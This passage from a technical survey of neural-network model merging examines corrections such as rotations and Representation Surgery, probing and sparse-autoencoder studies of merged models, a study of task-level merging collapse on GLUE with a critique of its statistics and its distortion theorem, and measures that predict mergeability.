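choosing $A$ and $b$ to bring the merged encoder's hidden states as close as possible to the specialist's on the same inputs. They compared six versions, including these four:

- An affine correction allows any matrix $A$ and any shift $b$.
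- A linear correction allows any $A$ but no shift.
- An orthogonal correction requires $A^\top A=I$ and no shift, so it can only rotate or reflect.
- A scaling correction allows only a diagonal $A$, which stretches each coordinate separately.

The corrections with more freedom than a rotation came within about 2% of the specialists' accuracy, and restricting the matrix to a rotation lowered accuracy only slightly more. Kong and colleagues list scaling as the strictest of the six corrections, but it is a different kind of restriction. It can stretch coordinates but can't mix them, so it can't undo most rotations.

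Success with a rotation is more informative than success with a freer correction. A rotation can't pull apart two classes that overlap, because it leaves every distance as it was. If it restores the accuracy, the merged encoder must already have kept the classes apart. It also costs nothing at run time. For a hidden state $g$ and a class vector $w$,

$$\langle Ag,\,w\rangle=\langle g,\,A^\top w\rangle,$$

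so rotating the hidden state gives the same scores as rotating the head's weights the other way.

A February 2026 revision of the work gives exact figures for a rotation alone. It also adds eight image classifiers, the CLIP specialists from the earlier merging experiments. Their heads consist of CLIP's encodings of the class names. All the corrected rows start from task arithmetic, and the figures are average accuracy in percent.

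| Correction | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 64.3 |
| Rotation | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| Rotation and learned mask | 88.2 | 76.3 |
| Any linear map and learned mask | 89.9 | 76.5 |
| Specialists | 90.5 | 76.3 |

A rotation recovers two-thirds of the lost accuracy on text but only a third on images. Kong and colleagues conclude that the damage is mainly rotational, which is reasonable for the text models but doesn't fit the image models. Even on text, the rotation leaves a four-point gap, more than the earlier comparison suggested. One possible reason is that the researchers use a penalty to encourage $A$ to be orthogonal instead of requiring it to be, so a weaker penalty would let $A$ do more than rotate.

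The learned mask closes most of the remaining gap, but it changes the encoder itself by multiplying each weight in the merged task vector by a number between 0 and 1. The high scores in the rows that use the mask therefore don't show what the original merged encoder contained. The comparison also has no row for the mask alone, so the rotation's share of the combined gain is unknown.

Kong and colleagues fitted these corrections on the test inputs, using the specialist's hidden states as targets and no labels. When they used only a tenth of the test inputs, the rotation and mask together reached 83.2% on images, compared with 88.2% using all of them. Some of the difference may come from fitting the corrections on the same images used for scoring.

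Retraining the heads on a tenth of the image data gave 78.8%, slightly better than the rotation but about 12 points below the specialists. In the experiments by Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite described earlier, retraining the final classifier on merged features also recovered only part of the loss.

### Representation Surgery

An earlier repair allows a more flexible correction. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, measured how far the merged model's final hidden states are from the specialist's. They call this distance *representation bias*:

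$$d_t=\frac{1}{kN}\left\|Z_t^{\text{merged}}-Z_t^{\text{specialist}}\right\|_1,$$

where $Z_t$ lists the hidden states for $N$ inputs from task $t$, and $k$ is now the number of entries in each hidden state. The formula is simply the average absolute difference between matching entries.

Their method, *Surgery*, adds a small network for each task that estimates the difference and subtracts it:

$$\hat z=z-W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,z).$$

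In the smaller CLIP models, $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses the 512 entries of the hidden state $z$ to 16, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands them again. Yang and colleagues trained these matrices on unlabelled test images to match the specialist's hidden states. For task arithmetic, average accuracy over the eight image tasks rose from 69.1% to 80.9%. On the satellite photos, representation bias fell from 0.30 to 0.13.

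They argue that representation bias is a major cause of poor merges, because the methods with less bias also scored higher. That comparison covers only a few methods, and Kong and colleagues object that hidden states can move without losing information. The cat and dog example supports the objection, since its representation bias is 3.5, which is large for numbers between 1 and 4, yet no information is lost. A small bias can also hide a complete loss of information. If a cat at (2.1, 2) and a dog at (2, 2.1) both moved to (2.05, 2.05), the bias would be only 0.05, but no head could tell them apart.

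Surgery's results put a lower limit on what the merged hidden states contain. The correction receives only the merged hidden state, so any information about a particular image that it passes to the head must come from that state. But this shows little by itself, because a sufficiently powerful classifier could also recover the class from the raw pixels. The result's significance depends on how simple the correction is and how well it works on a model without the specialist's training. Applying Surgery to the base model's hidden states would be a good control.

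### Damage before the last layer

Correcting the last hidden state recovers only part of the accuracy lost in merging. In *SurgeryV2* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), making the correction network 20 times larger raised task arithmetic's accuracy from 80.9% to 85.8%, compared with 90.5% for the specialists. Making it 100 times larger brought no substantial further gain. By this measure, a flexible correction network can recover about three-quarters of the lost image accuracy from the last hidden state, while a rotation recovers a third.

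Representation bias was present in every layer and grew with depth, so the researchers added a correction to each layer. On a larger CLIP model, this raised task arithmetic from 84.5% to 92.8%, compared with 91.1% for a last-layer correction with the same number of parameters and 94.2% for the specialists. If correcting earlier layers helps, a mismatch with the head can't be the whole problem. But correcting every layer also moves the merged network's computation back towards the specialist's, so this result is weaker evidence of what the uncorrected merge preserved.

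In language models, which compute a hidden state for every token (a word or part of a word), the bias can also grow along the text. Sharma, Padala and Subramanian (2026), in *DARTS*, merged three Llama-2-7B models specialized in instructions, mathematics and code. In the final layer, the bias after the first 100 tokens was often two to three times as large as in the first 50. They attribute this to errors building up, because each token draws on earlier tokens whose hidden states have already shifted.

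They also point out that errors of equal size can have very different effects. When the specialist gives one token nearly all the probability, a moderate shift leaves the choice unchanged. When several tokens are about equally likely, a small shift can change the choice and all the text after it. Their correction gives more weight to the uncertain positions and learns a separate adjustment for each position in the text. An average distance over all tokens would not show either pattern.

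### Probing merged language models

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, compared the abilities of merged language models with the information that probes can read from them. They merged the 7-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 with the mathematics version and, separately, with the code version, using five methods for each pair: Linear, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES.

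The behavioural tests were benchmarks of reasoning, hard mathematics, science and general knowledge. The hidden states were tested with Flash-Holmes, a shortened version of a benchmark with more than 160 probing tasks. In each task, a linear probe is trained on the model's last layer to detect one linguistic property. The properties cover morphology (word structure), syntax (sentence structure), semantics, reasoning and discourse.

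The better merged models mostly scored between their two parents on benchmarks, while TIES and DARE-TIES merges often scored below both. But probes recovered more information about morphology and syntax from many merged models than from either parent. This was clearest for the instruction and mathematics pair, where merges made with nearly every method beat both parents on both kinds of information. The gains were smaller with the code model.

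The study's summary describes the link between probe scores and benchmark scores as a weak rank correlation, but its main text reports Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves and not their order. The strongest, for morphology and syntax, range from 0.14 to 0.33, and even 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation. The study also covers only ten merged models plus their parents, and merges of the same pair are closely related. If each model counts as one data point, correlations of this size are hard to distinguish from zero.

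The probes and the benchmarks test different things, so comparing their results doesn't show that useful information failed to reach the models' answers. A model can encode verb tense perfectly and still fail a physics question for unrelated reasons. A better test would pair each probe with a task that requires the same information. For example, a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural could be paired with a test of whether the model prefers the matching verb form.

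It is also unclear what the higher probe scores mean. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a probe for grammatical categories may instead be recognising individual words, since many words nearly always belong to one category. Merging could then raise the score just by leaving more information about word identity in the last layer. That might be a sign of weaker processing, if the parents' last layers had replaced some of this information with predictions of the next word. Probing every layer would help to test this, but Sigrist and Waldis probed only the last one.

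### Readable information that a model does not use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a hidden state can carry leftover information from earlier processing that later layers never access. Experiments on unmerged models show that this happens.

To close a sequence of brackets correctly, a transformer needs to know the most recent bracket that is still open. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read this bracket, the nesting depth and a measure of distance within the nested structure. Blocking the model's attention to the most recent open bracket made performance collapse, but removing the parts of the hidden state that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect.

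*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, probes read the count accurately from the object positions in the final layer, although changing the hidden states there no longer affected the answer. A failed probe can also mislead, because in the middle layers probes recovered little about the count, yet replacing the hidden states flipped the answer.

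*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports the closest match to a merged classifier with an old head. It looked only at cases where a language model had picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer found the correct answer in 73.9% of these cases, compared with about 2% for guessing. The probe's target is the same answer the model needed to output, so this result is much stronger evidence of unused information than a comparison between a grammar score and a mathematics score.

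The same design would suit the merged Gemma model that lost its ability to grade harm. A probe could look for the correct harm level in the model's hidden states on prompts the model got wrong. The probe would need to be more accurate there than the same probe on the base model and on the refusal model, since either might encode the harm level without the classifier's training. If it were, that would show that some of the classifier's information had survived, and intervening on the hidden states could then test whether the merged model uses it.

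### Which features persist through a merge?

Probes look for properties that a researcher has chosen in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead learns its own list of *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable in the text. It is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. In simplified form, for an activation vector $x$,

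$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\bar x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d,$$

where $\bar x$ is a centred version of $x$, and each entry of $f$ gives the strength of one feature. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|f\|_1.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of $x$, and the second pushes most features to zero.

Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, used this method on single-layer language models. They trained a base model on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple English stories. A SLERP merge of the two was about 20% less accurate than each specialist in its own subject and about 20% more accurate than the base model.

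A separate autoencoder with 16,384 features was trained for each of the four models. A feature counted as persisting if its correlation with some feature in the next model exceeded 0.8 across three million tokens. Only 959 of the base model's features persisted into either specialist. In the merged model, 1,210 features could be traced to at least one specialist. Of these, 729 had first appeared during fine-tuning, and 481 came from the base model.

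Most of the features that lasted from the base model to the merge related to code. Among those that passed through the Lua specialist, 20% tracked punctuation and 5% tracked formatting such as indentation and line breaks. One feature that responds to variable assignments appeared in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.85. Another, for Python error-handling code, had no close match in the Lua specialist (the best correlation was 0.41). It disappeared during fine-tuning, so its loss is not evidence about merging.

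The 1,210 matches are only about 7% of the merged model's feature list, but merging did not necessarily destroy the rest. Sparse autoencoders can learn different features even from the same data, a reproducibility problem that *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses. Horn and Elliott also trained each autoencoder on a different mixture of text, which could change its features further. Training two autoencoders on the same merged model and counting their matches would show how many features fail to match even when the model is the same.

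A match is also limited evidence of function because correlation ignores strength. A feature that fires on the same tokens at half its former strength has a correlation of 1 with the original, but it could be too weak to affect the output, like the weight row in the first section. Researchers could test this by switching off the assignment feature in the Lua specialist and in the merged model, then comparing how much worse each model gets at predicting code.

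## Task combinations that fail under every merging method: weight conflict against hidden-state distance

*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the specialists' hidden states before merging to see whether they predict which merges fail. Some tasks lost much of their accuracy under every merging method. Conflict between the specialists' weights did not significantly predict these losses, but the distance between their hidden states usually did. However, 28 pairs of models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between weight conflict and the losses. The largest loss may also be partly due to a mix-up over answer labels.

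### Eight language tasks and 25 groups of adapters

Cao and colleagues used eight base models with up to 14 billion parameters: three from the Qwen2.5 family, two from Llama and three from T5. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each of eight tasks from GLUE, an English-language benchmark (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). For each base model, they merged the eight specialists by linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP. They also drew 25 random groups of eight LoRA adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection for Mistral-7B, and merged each group with the first three methods.

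They measured each task's *merging loss*, the percentage change from the specialist's score:

$$L=\left(\frac{\text{merged score}}{\text{specialist's score}}-1\right)\times100\%.$$

The paper calls a severe loss *merging collapse* but sets no threshold for it. Collapse was common by any reasonable threshold. In two-thirds of the adapter groups, the worst task lost more than 30%, and only one group kept every task within 10% of its specialist's performance.

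The table averages the losses on GLUE over the three Qwen2.5 models, in percent.

| Task | What the model decides | Four methods without DARE | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 1.9 | 42.5 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | 3.0 | 55.8 |
| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 4.2 | 19.8 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 6.6 | 60.9 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence answer a question? | 11.9 | 46.6 |
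| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 15.6 | 25.7 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 27.0 | 22.5 |
| WNLI | What does a pronoun refer to? | 68.2 | 50.7 |

The 27% merging loss on QQP understates the damage. About 63% of QQP's question pairs are not duplicates, according to Wang, Singh and colleagues, and 13 of the 15 merged Qwen2.5 models score between 62.4% and 63.2%. These models probably answer "not a duplicate" every time, or nearly every time. If so, they have lost any useful ability to detect duplicates, and the loss is under 30% only because a constant answer scores about 63%.

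DARE's failures look different. On the 7-billion-parameter model, its merge scored exactly 0% on both grammar and film reviews, probably because it had stopped giving valid answers, like the merged harm classifiers.

### Does the task matter more than the method?

Cao and colleagues tested this with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the spread within each group. On GLUE, grouping the losses by task gave a p-value of about $2\times10^{-36}$, so chance would almost never produce differences that large. Grouping them by method gave 0.575, so chance could easily explain those differences. For the adapter groups, the p-values were about $2\times10^{-7}$ for task and 0.987 for method. Cao and colleagues conclude that incompatible tasks, rather than poor merging methods, cause collapse.

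However, the five methods are closer to three distinct ones, so their results were unlikely to differ much. Task arithmetic, as Cao and colleagues define it, is the same as Linear averaging, and SLERP can come very close to it, as it did in the Gemma merge. On the Qwen2.5 models, these three methods never differ by more than three percentage points on any task.

DARE does differ, with an average loss of 41% on the Qwen2.5 models, compared with 17 to 19% for the other methods. The same kind of test on the printed Qwen2.5 losses gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the effect of method, so the choice of method clearly matters on these models if DARE is one of the options.

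WNLI has a large influence in the other direction, accounting for about 79% of the variation between task averages in those 120 losses. If WNLI is removed and DARE is kept, the p-value for task rises to about 0.17. Removing both makes the task effect strong again, because QQP and MRPC consistently lose more than film reviews or MNLI. So the claim doesn't depend on a single odd task for averaging and TIES, but DARE fails on a different set of tasks. The tiny p-values overstate the certainty because the test treats near-copies of the same merge as independent results.

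### WNLI and its 71 questions

*Human vs. Muppet* (2019) reports that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had yet beaten the strategy of always giving the most common answer on WNLI, and that several papers attributed this to the task itself. The WNLI validation set has only 71 examples, so each answer is worth 1.4 points. All the Qwen2.5 scores for WNLI correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 71.

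The merged models score far below random guessing, and the larger ones score worse. The last column of this table gives the Linear merge's score with every answer reversed. All figures are percentages.

| Qwen2.5 model | Specialist | Linear merge | Linear merge, answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 73.2 | 38.0 | 62.0 |
| 7B | 78.9 | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| 14B | 84.5 | 12.7 | 87.3 |

The largest merge gets 9 of 71 examples right. A model that had lost the skill and was guessing would get about half right, so this merge must still separate the two kinds of example quite well but attach the wrong answer to each. With their answers reversed, the 7B and 14B merges do slightly better than their specialists.

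One possible cause is how the labels are coded. In Hugging Face's copy of *GLUE*, the label for "the second sentence follows from the first" is 1 in WNLI but 0 in RTE, QNLI and MNLI. If Cao and colleagues trained their models on these numbers, three specialists learned one code and the WNLI specialist learned the opposite, so an average of all eight might well use the majority's code. They do not say how they presented the labels, and this explanation would fail if the models output words instead of numbers.

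The other candidate explanation is memorisation. Wang, Singh and colleagues report that some WNLI validation examples share a sentence with a training example but have the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training set gets them wrong. This explanation seems less natural because the specialists saw the same training set and scored 73 to 85%, though merging could have weakened what they learned beyond memorisation.

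Retraining the WNLI specialist with its two labels swapped, then merging again, would show whether label coding caused the collapse in accuracy, the most severe in the study. If accuracy recovered, it would mean that the original merged model had kept the skill but output the labels in reverse.

### Four measures of weight conflict and one of hidden states

To look for predictors, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists and compared each pair's losses with four measures of conflict between the task vectors. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the changes to weight $j$ in two specialists, and let $S$ be the set of weights where these changes differ in sign.

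- The *magnitude change ratio* is $\sum_j|a_j-b_j|\,/\sum_j(|a_j|+|b_j|)$. It is 0 for identical updates and 1 for exactly opposite ones.
- The *sign change ratio* is the number of weights in $S$ divided by the number of all weights.
- The *conflicting magnitude change ratio* has the same denominator as the first measure but adds up $|a_j-b_j|$ only over $S$. It gives the share of the total change that lies in weights with a sign conflict.
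- The fourth measure is the cosine similarity of the two task vectors.

The fifth measure requires running the specialists. Cao and colleagues took five examples from each task, ran every specialist on all of them, and computed the average distance $d_{ij}$ between the last-layer hidden states of specialists $i$ and $j$. They then rescaled the distances:

$$\text{similarity}(i,j)=\frac{d_{\max}-d_{ij}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}.$$

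The closest pair in the group scores 1 and the most distant pair scores 0. Among the GLUE specialists, MRPC and RTE were the closest pair, while MRPC and WNLI were the most distant. Because the scale depends on the group, a similarity of 0.5 in one group can't be compared directly with 0.5 in another.

The table gives the p-value for the correlation between each measure and the merging loss.

| Measure | TIES | Linear | DARE | SLERP | Task arithmetic |
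|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude change ratio | 0.192 | 0.098 | 0.834 | 0.085 | 0.186 |
| Sign change ratio | 0.379 | 0.460 | 0.882 | 0.408 | 0.659 |
| Conflicting magnitude change ratio | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.979 | 0.156 | 0.235 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.262 | 0.459 | 0.635 | 0.444 | 0.296 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

No weight measure falls below the usual threshold of 0.05, and hidden-state similarity does so under every method except DARE.

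### What 28 pairs can show

A p-value doesn't measure the strength of a relationship, and Cao and colleagues don't report the correlations, but they can be estimated from the p-values and the number of pairs. The significant results for hidden states correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6 in magnitude. The lowest p-value for a weight measure, 0.085, corresponds to a weaker but not negligible correlation of about 0.33.

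With 28 pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.37 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than four times in ten. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that hidden-state distance is the better predictor, but only weak evidence that weight conflict predicts nothing. Cao and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a relationship, although they report "minimal correlation" in their abstract.

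The pairs are also not independent, since each of the eight specialists appears in seven of them. WNLI is the most distant specialist on average, followed by QQP, and 13 of the 28 pairs contain at least one of the two. If those pairs also merge badly, two unusual tasks could produce most of the correlation. A Mantel test would account for this dependence by repeatedly shuffling the eight task names and recalculating the correlation.

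A language model's last hidden state largely determines its next word, so two specialists that express the same judgement with different labels will look far apart at the last layer. If label coding explains WNLI's losses, it might also explain part of WNLI's hidden-state distance.

### From pairs to groups

Cao and colleagues gave each task in their eight-model merges a *merging difficulty score*, 1 divided by the task's average similarity to the others. WNLI scored 4.89 and QQP 2.51, while the other six GLUE tasks scored between 1.47 and 1.78. The score correlated significantly with each task's smallest loss under any method, on GLUE ($p=0.003$) and in all three adapter groups they examined.

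On GLUE, the correlation between a task's difficulty score and how much it lost does not depend on WNLI. Calculated from the printed figures, it is 0.89 with all eight tasks and 0.96 without WNLI, although the second value depends mostly on QQP. Adapter group (b) is less convincing, because the score identified the worst task but did not rank the rest. That task had a score of 8.15 and lost at least 68% under every method. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.76 to −0.16. Among the other tasks, one with a score of only 1.62 lost at least 30%, while one with a score of 2.78 lost 7 to 16%.

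Cao and colleagues then used the score to choose tasks. In group (a), one adapter had a score of 5.05 and lost 70.8% under TIES. They replaced it with adapters that were more similar to the others, making two new groups:

| | Original group | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst difficulty score | 5.05 | 2.52 | 2.89 |
| Worst loss (%) | −70.8 | −17.8 | −19.1 |

The improvement is large, but replacing the failed adapter with almost any other would have produced a large improvement, because the next-worst task in the original group lost only 15.5%. The worst losses in the new groups are slightly higher than 15.5%.

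About a third of the 25 random groups had no task that lost more than 30%. If tasks failed independently, that would imply a failure rate of about 13% per task, and two random replacements would also both avoid such a loss about three times in four. The experiment needed a control group with replacements chosen at random or, better, for a high difficulty score.

### The distortion theorem

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why distant hidden states should make merging fail. It treats each specialist as a point in space. The distance between two points is the typical distance between the two models' hidden states on the same inputs:

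$$d(i,j)=\sqrt{\mathbb E_x\|h_i(x)-h_j(x)\|^2},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is specialist $i$'s hidden state for input $x$. The largest such distance in the group is the diameter, $\Delta$. A merged model is one more point, and its *distortion* is the squared distance to whichever specialist is farthest from it.

To keep the distortion low, the merged model should sit at the centre of the smallest ball that encloses all the specialists. The distortion there is the square of the ball's radius. The theorem puts this best possible value, $D^*$, between two limits:

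$$\frac14\Delta^2\ \le\ D^*\ \le\ \frac{k}{2(k+1)}\Delta^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality. If two specialists are $\Delta$ apart, no point can be closer than $\Delta/2$ to both. The upper limit comes from Jung's theorem of 1901 on enclosing balls, and for a large $k$ it is close to $\tfrac12\Delta^2$.

The theorem goes on to state that the best distortion is exactly $\tfrac14\Delta^2$, so that the diameter alone determines whether a group can merge. This is true for two models but not in general. Put three models at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. The centre is $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ from each corner, which gives a distortion of $1/3$, and no other point does better. For $n$ models at equal distances, the best distortion is

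$$\frac{n-1}{2n}\Delta^2,$$

which is $7/16$ of $\Delta^2$ for eight. If seven of the eight models coincided and only one stood apart, the diameter would be the same but the best distortion would be $1/4$. The paper's introduction makes a different mistake and presents the upper limit as a floor that no merge can beat. Two models are a counterexample, since their midpoint has a distortion of $\tfrac14\Delta^2$.

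These errors are repairable, but the assumption behind the upper limit is a bigger problem. The assumption is *linear mode connectivity*, defined in the theorem to mean that every weighted average of the specialists has the same low training loss. In merging collapse an average performs badly, so the assumption is false on at least one task for any group that has collapsed. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can guarantee a low loss even at the midpoint between two modern networks.

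The proof also requires that averaging the weights averages the hidden states, on the grounds that linear mode connectivity implies this. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) instead presents the near-linear behaviour of hidden states as the stronger property, which implies linear mode connectivity when it holds in the last layer. Even that property requires only that the merged hidden state point in the same direction as the average, and its length may differ.

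The lower limit still holds because it needs none of these assumptions, so merging specialists whose hidden states are far apart must move at least one specialist's states a long way. But whether that ruins a task depends on how the states move, as the rotated cats and dogs in the previous section illustrate, and on which inputs are affected. Two specialists could differ greatly on film reviews without harming a merged model's grammar judgements. Only 5 of the 40 inputs used to compute each GLUE distance come from the task in question.

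### Predicting success from 28 measures

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, ran a larger search for predictors on image models. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. One method, TSV, reduces the overlap between the main directions of the two updates before adding them. For each pair, they computed 28 measures of weights, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights or input. They fitted a weighted sum of the 28 measures to predict how much accuracy the merge would keep, and tested it on pairs containing a task left out of the fitting.

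The correlation between predicted and actual results on these held-out pairs ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 across the methods and two sizes of image patch. The measures therefore seem to account for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation (the square of the correlation). The table shows the correlations for some single measures and for the full set on one CLIP version.

| Measure | Task arithmetic | Plain average | TSV | TIES | DARE |
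|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between task vectors | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Distance between task vectors | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Overlap of least-changed input directions | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Distance between average activations | −0.17 | −0.31 | −0.45 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| Dot product of average activations | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
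| Distance between encoder gradients | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| All 28, on held-out tasks | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Activation distance is the measure most similar to Cao and colleagues'. Its correlation with merging outcomes has the same sign under all five methods, but it is weak for task arithmetic and TIES. It is stronger for plain averaging, which adds the same two task vectors as task arithmetic and differs only in how strongly it scales the sum. A measure of compatibility between two models can therefore apparently work at one scaling strength and fail at another.

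Zhou and colleagues emphasise gradients because the distance between encoder gradients had a negative weight in the fitted sum for every method and both CLIP versions. Removing all gradient measures lowered the held-out correlation by 0.15 on one version and 0.13 on the other, the largest average drop for any category. They describe the signal as gradient alignment, but the cosine between encoder gradients, which measures alignment directly, has correlations of only −0.03 to 0.09. The distance also depends on the gradients' size, so it may partly reflect how well each specialist fits its own task. In a small follow-up, penalising large gradients during fine-tuning improved the merges by just 0.41 points on average.

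### What the base model already knows

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, propose that whether an update survives merging depends mostly on the base model. They trained LoRA adapters to each correct one wrong answer by Llama-3.2-3B to a question about a person, place or other entity, and 639 succeeded. They merged each of these repeatedly with random sets of the others and recorded how often the corrected answer survived. Corrections survived more often when the base model had already given the right answer nearly as much probability as its top answer.

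This fits the simple weight row in the first section. If a small push is enough to change the answer, half the push may still be enough. The base model got every question wrong, so a surviving answer shows that the merged model gained something from training.

Their second experiment, on 81 tasks from Lots-of-LoRAs, is harder to interpret. Merged models were more accurate on tasks where the base model was already accurate. But a merged model could match the base model's accuracy without keeping any of the adapter's contribution, so some of this relationship is built into the score. Cao and colleagues' merging loss has the same weakness, because neither measure subtracts the base model's own performance.

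Rahamim and colleagues argue that mergeability is a property of the update, not of its partners. They show that the most robust adapters kept their answers whichever group they were merged with. But they had chosen those adapters because they survived every earlier merge with random partners, so the result is weak evidence about fragile ones. Zhou and colleagues reject the idea that mergeability is fixed, since the useful predictors changed with the merging method and involved both models in a pair. The two views are compatible if some updates survive nearly any merge and whether the rest survive depends on their partners.

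The base model's initial ability on each task might also help explain Cao and colleagues' result. A task that the base model can barely do may require larger changes to the hidden states, which would put its specialist far from the others and give it more performance to lose in merging. Adding the base model's score on each task to their analysis would show whether hidden-state distance predicts anything beyond what that score does.

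### Which weight statistics predict anything?

Cosine similarity between task vectors has been the worst predictor of merging outcomes. It was not significant in the 28 language-model pairs, and its correlations in the 190 image-model pairs were all below 0.1. The larger sample makes a strong linear relationship unlikely, at least for CLIP. The evidence against sign-conflict rates is weaker, because Zhou and colleagues did not include them and 28 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

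A very large norm may be a sign that an adapter will merge badly. Among Rahamim and colleagues' 81 tasks, the band of adapters that survived merging worst had an average norm of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 in the other four bands. There was no trend across those four, and for the single-question adapters the correlation between norm and survival was only 0.10. This agrees with the CLIP experiments by Yoshida and colleagues, in which unusually long task vectors damaged most merges.

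The best single weight statistic in the image study was the overlap between the input directions that two updates change least. Its correlation reached 0.28 for TIES, which accounts for about 8% of the variation, and it was useless for plain averaging. With only 28 pairs, a correlation of that size would usually go undetected. Measures that require running the models did better in both studies, but they also fail in some cases. The next section describes an activation measure that did not track collapse at all.

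## Removing the interaction between two merged skills: an activation measure that does not track collapse

Task vectors can interact even when they change different weights, as in the earlier two-weight network. The same network, $y=w_2w_1x$ with both weights equal to 1, can be used to measure the interaction. Skill A now adds 0.5 to $w_1$, and skill B adds 0.5 to $w_2$. Each skill alone raises the output from $x$ to $1.5x$, so if the two effects simply added, the merged network would output $2x$. It outputs $1.5\times1.5\,x=2.25x$. The extra $0.25x$ is the *cross-term*, the part of the merged output that the separate effects do not account for.

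The cross-term is a plausible cause when a merge fails. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Chencheng Zhu tested this by deleting the cross-term from merged language models that had collapsed, and the models stayed collapsed. The evidence that deleting it doesn't reverse collapse is fairly good for one kind of merge and weak for others.

The earlier version of the network, in which task A changed $w_2$ to 2 and task B changed $w_1$ to −1, shows how this can happen. For an input of 1, task A needs an output of 2. Task A's separate effect is +1 and task B's is −2, so without the cross-term the output would be $1+1-2=0$. This is still wrong because task B's effect alone is enough to ruin task A's output.

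### The cross-term in a language model

To measure the cross-term in a real network, Zhu runs one prompt through four models: the base model, the base plus task vector A, the base plus task vector B, and the merge. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state entering layer $\ell$, the cross-term there is

$$I_\ell=h_\ell^{AB}-h_\ell^{A}-h_\ell^{B}+h_\ell^{0}.$$

Without it, the merged model would be in the *additive state* $\bar h_\ell=h_\ell^{A}+h_\ell^{B}-h_\ell^{0}$.

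Earlier work had found this kind of leftover to be small. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, averaged the weights of specialists in different tasks and found that the merged model's hidden states were close to the average of the specialists' in both direction and length. They offered this as a reason merging works. Zhu reproduced the pattern, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.98, but the values were too similar across task pairs to explain why some pairs interact more than others.

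A layer can pass on a cross-term that it receives or create a new one. Let $F^{AB}$, $F^A$, $F^B$ and $F^0$ be the same layer in the four models. Zhu splits the outgoing cross-term exactly into three parts, $I_{\ell+1}=G_\ell+T_\ell+M_\ell$:

- Local generation, $G_\ell=F^{AB}(\bar h_\ell)-F^{A}(\bar h_\ell)-F^{B}(\bar h_\ell)+F^{0}(\bar h_\ell)$, is what appears when all four versions of the layer receive the same additive state.
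- Transport, $T_\ell=F^{AB}(h_\ell^{AB})-F^{AB}(\bar h_\ell)$, is what the merged layer makes of the cross-term already in its input.
- The remainder, $M_\ell$, arises because the four models really feed different states into the layer.

"Local generation" is a slightly misleading name. In the second layer of the two-weight example, $G$ and $T$ are both zero, and all of the $0.25x$ is in $M$ because it comes from skill B's weight acting on a state that skill A has changed. If the incoming cross-term were deleted, a layer would create $G+M$ anew.

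In Qwen2.5-1.5B, transport made up about 69% of the total, and each layer in the later half of the network increased the cross-term it received by about 8%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 65% and 14%.

### The experimental design

The specialists are LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-1.5B in six tasks: mathematics, code, instruction following, safety, summarization and translation. Each task has three adapters trained with different random seeds. A companion paper, *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (Zhu, Li and Cai, 2026), reports that each adapter was trained with two passes through 3,000 examples. For most of the pair experiments, Zhu rescaled the task vectors to a common length, because a short update can look additive merely by staying close to the base model.

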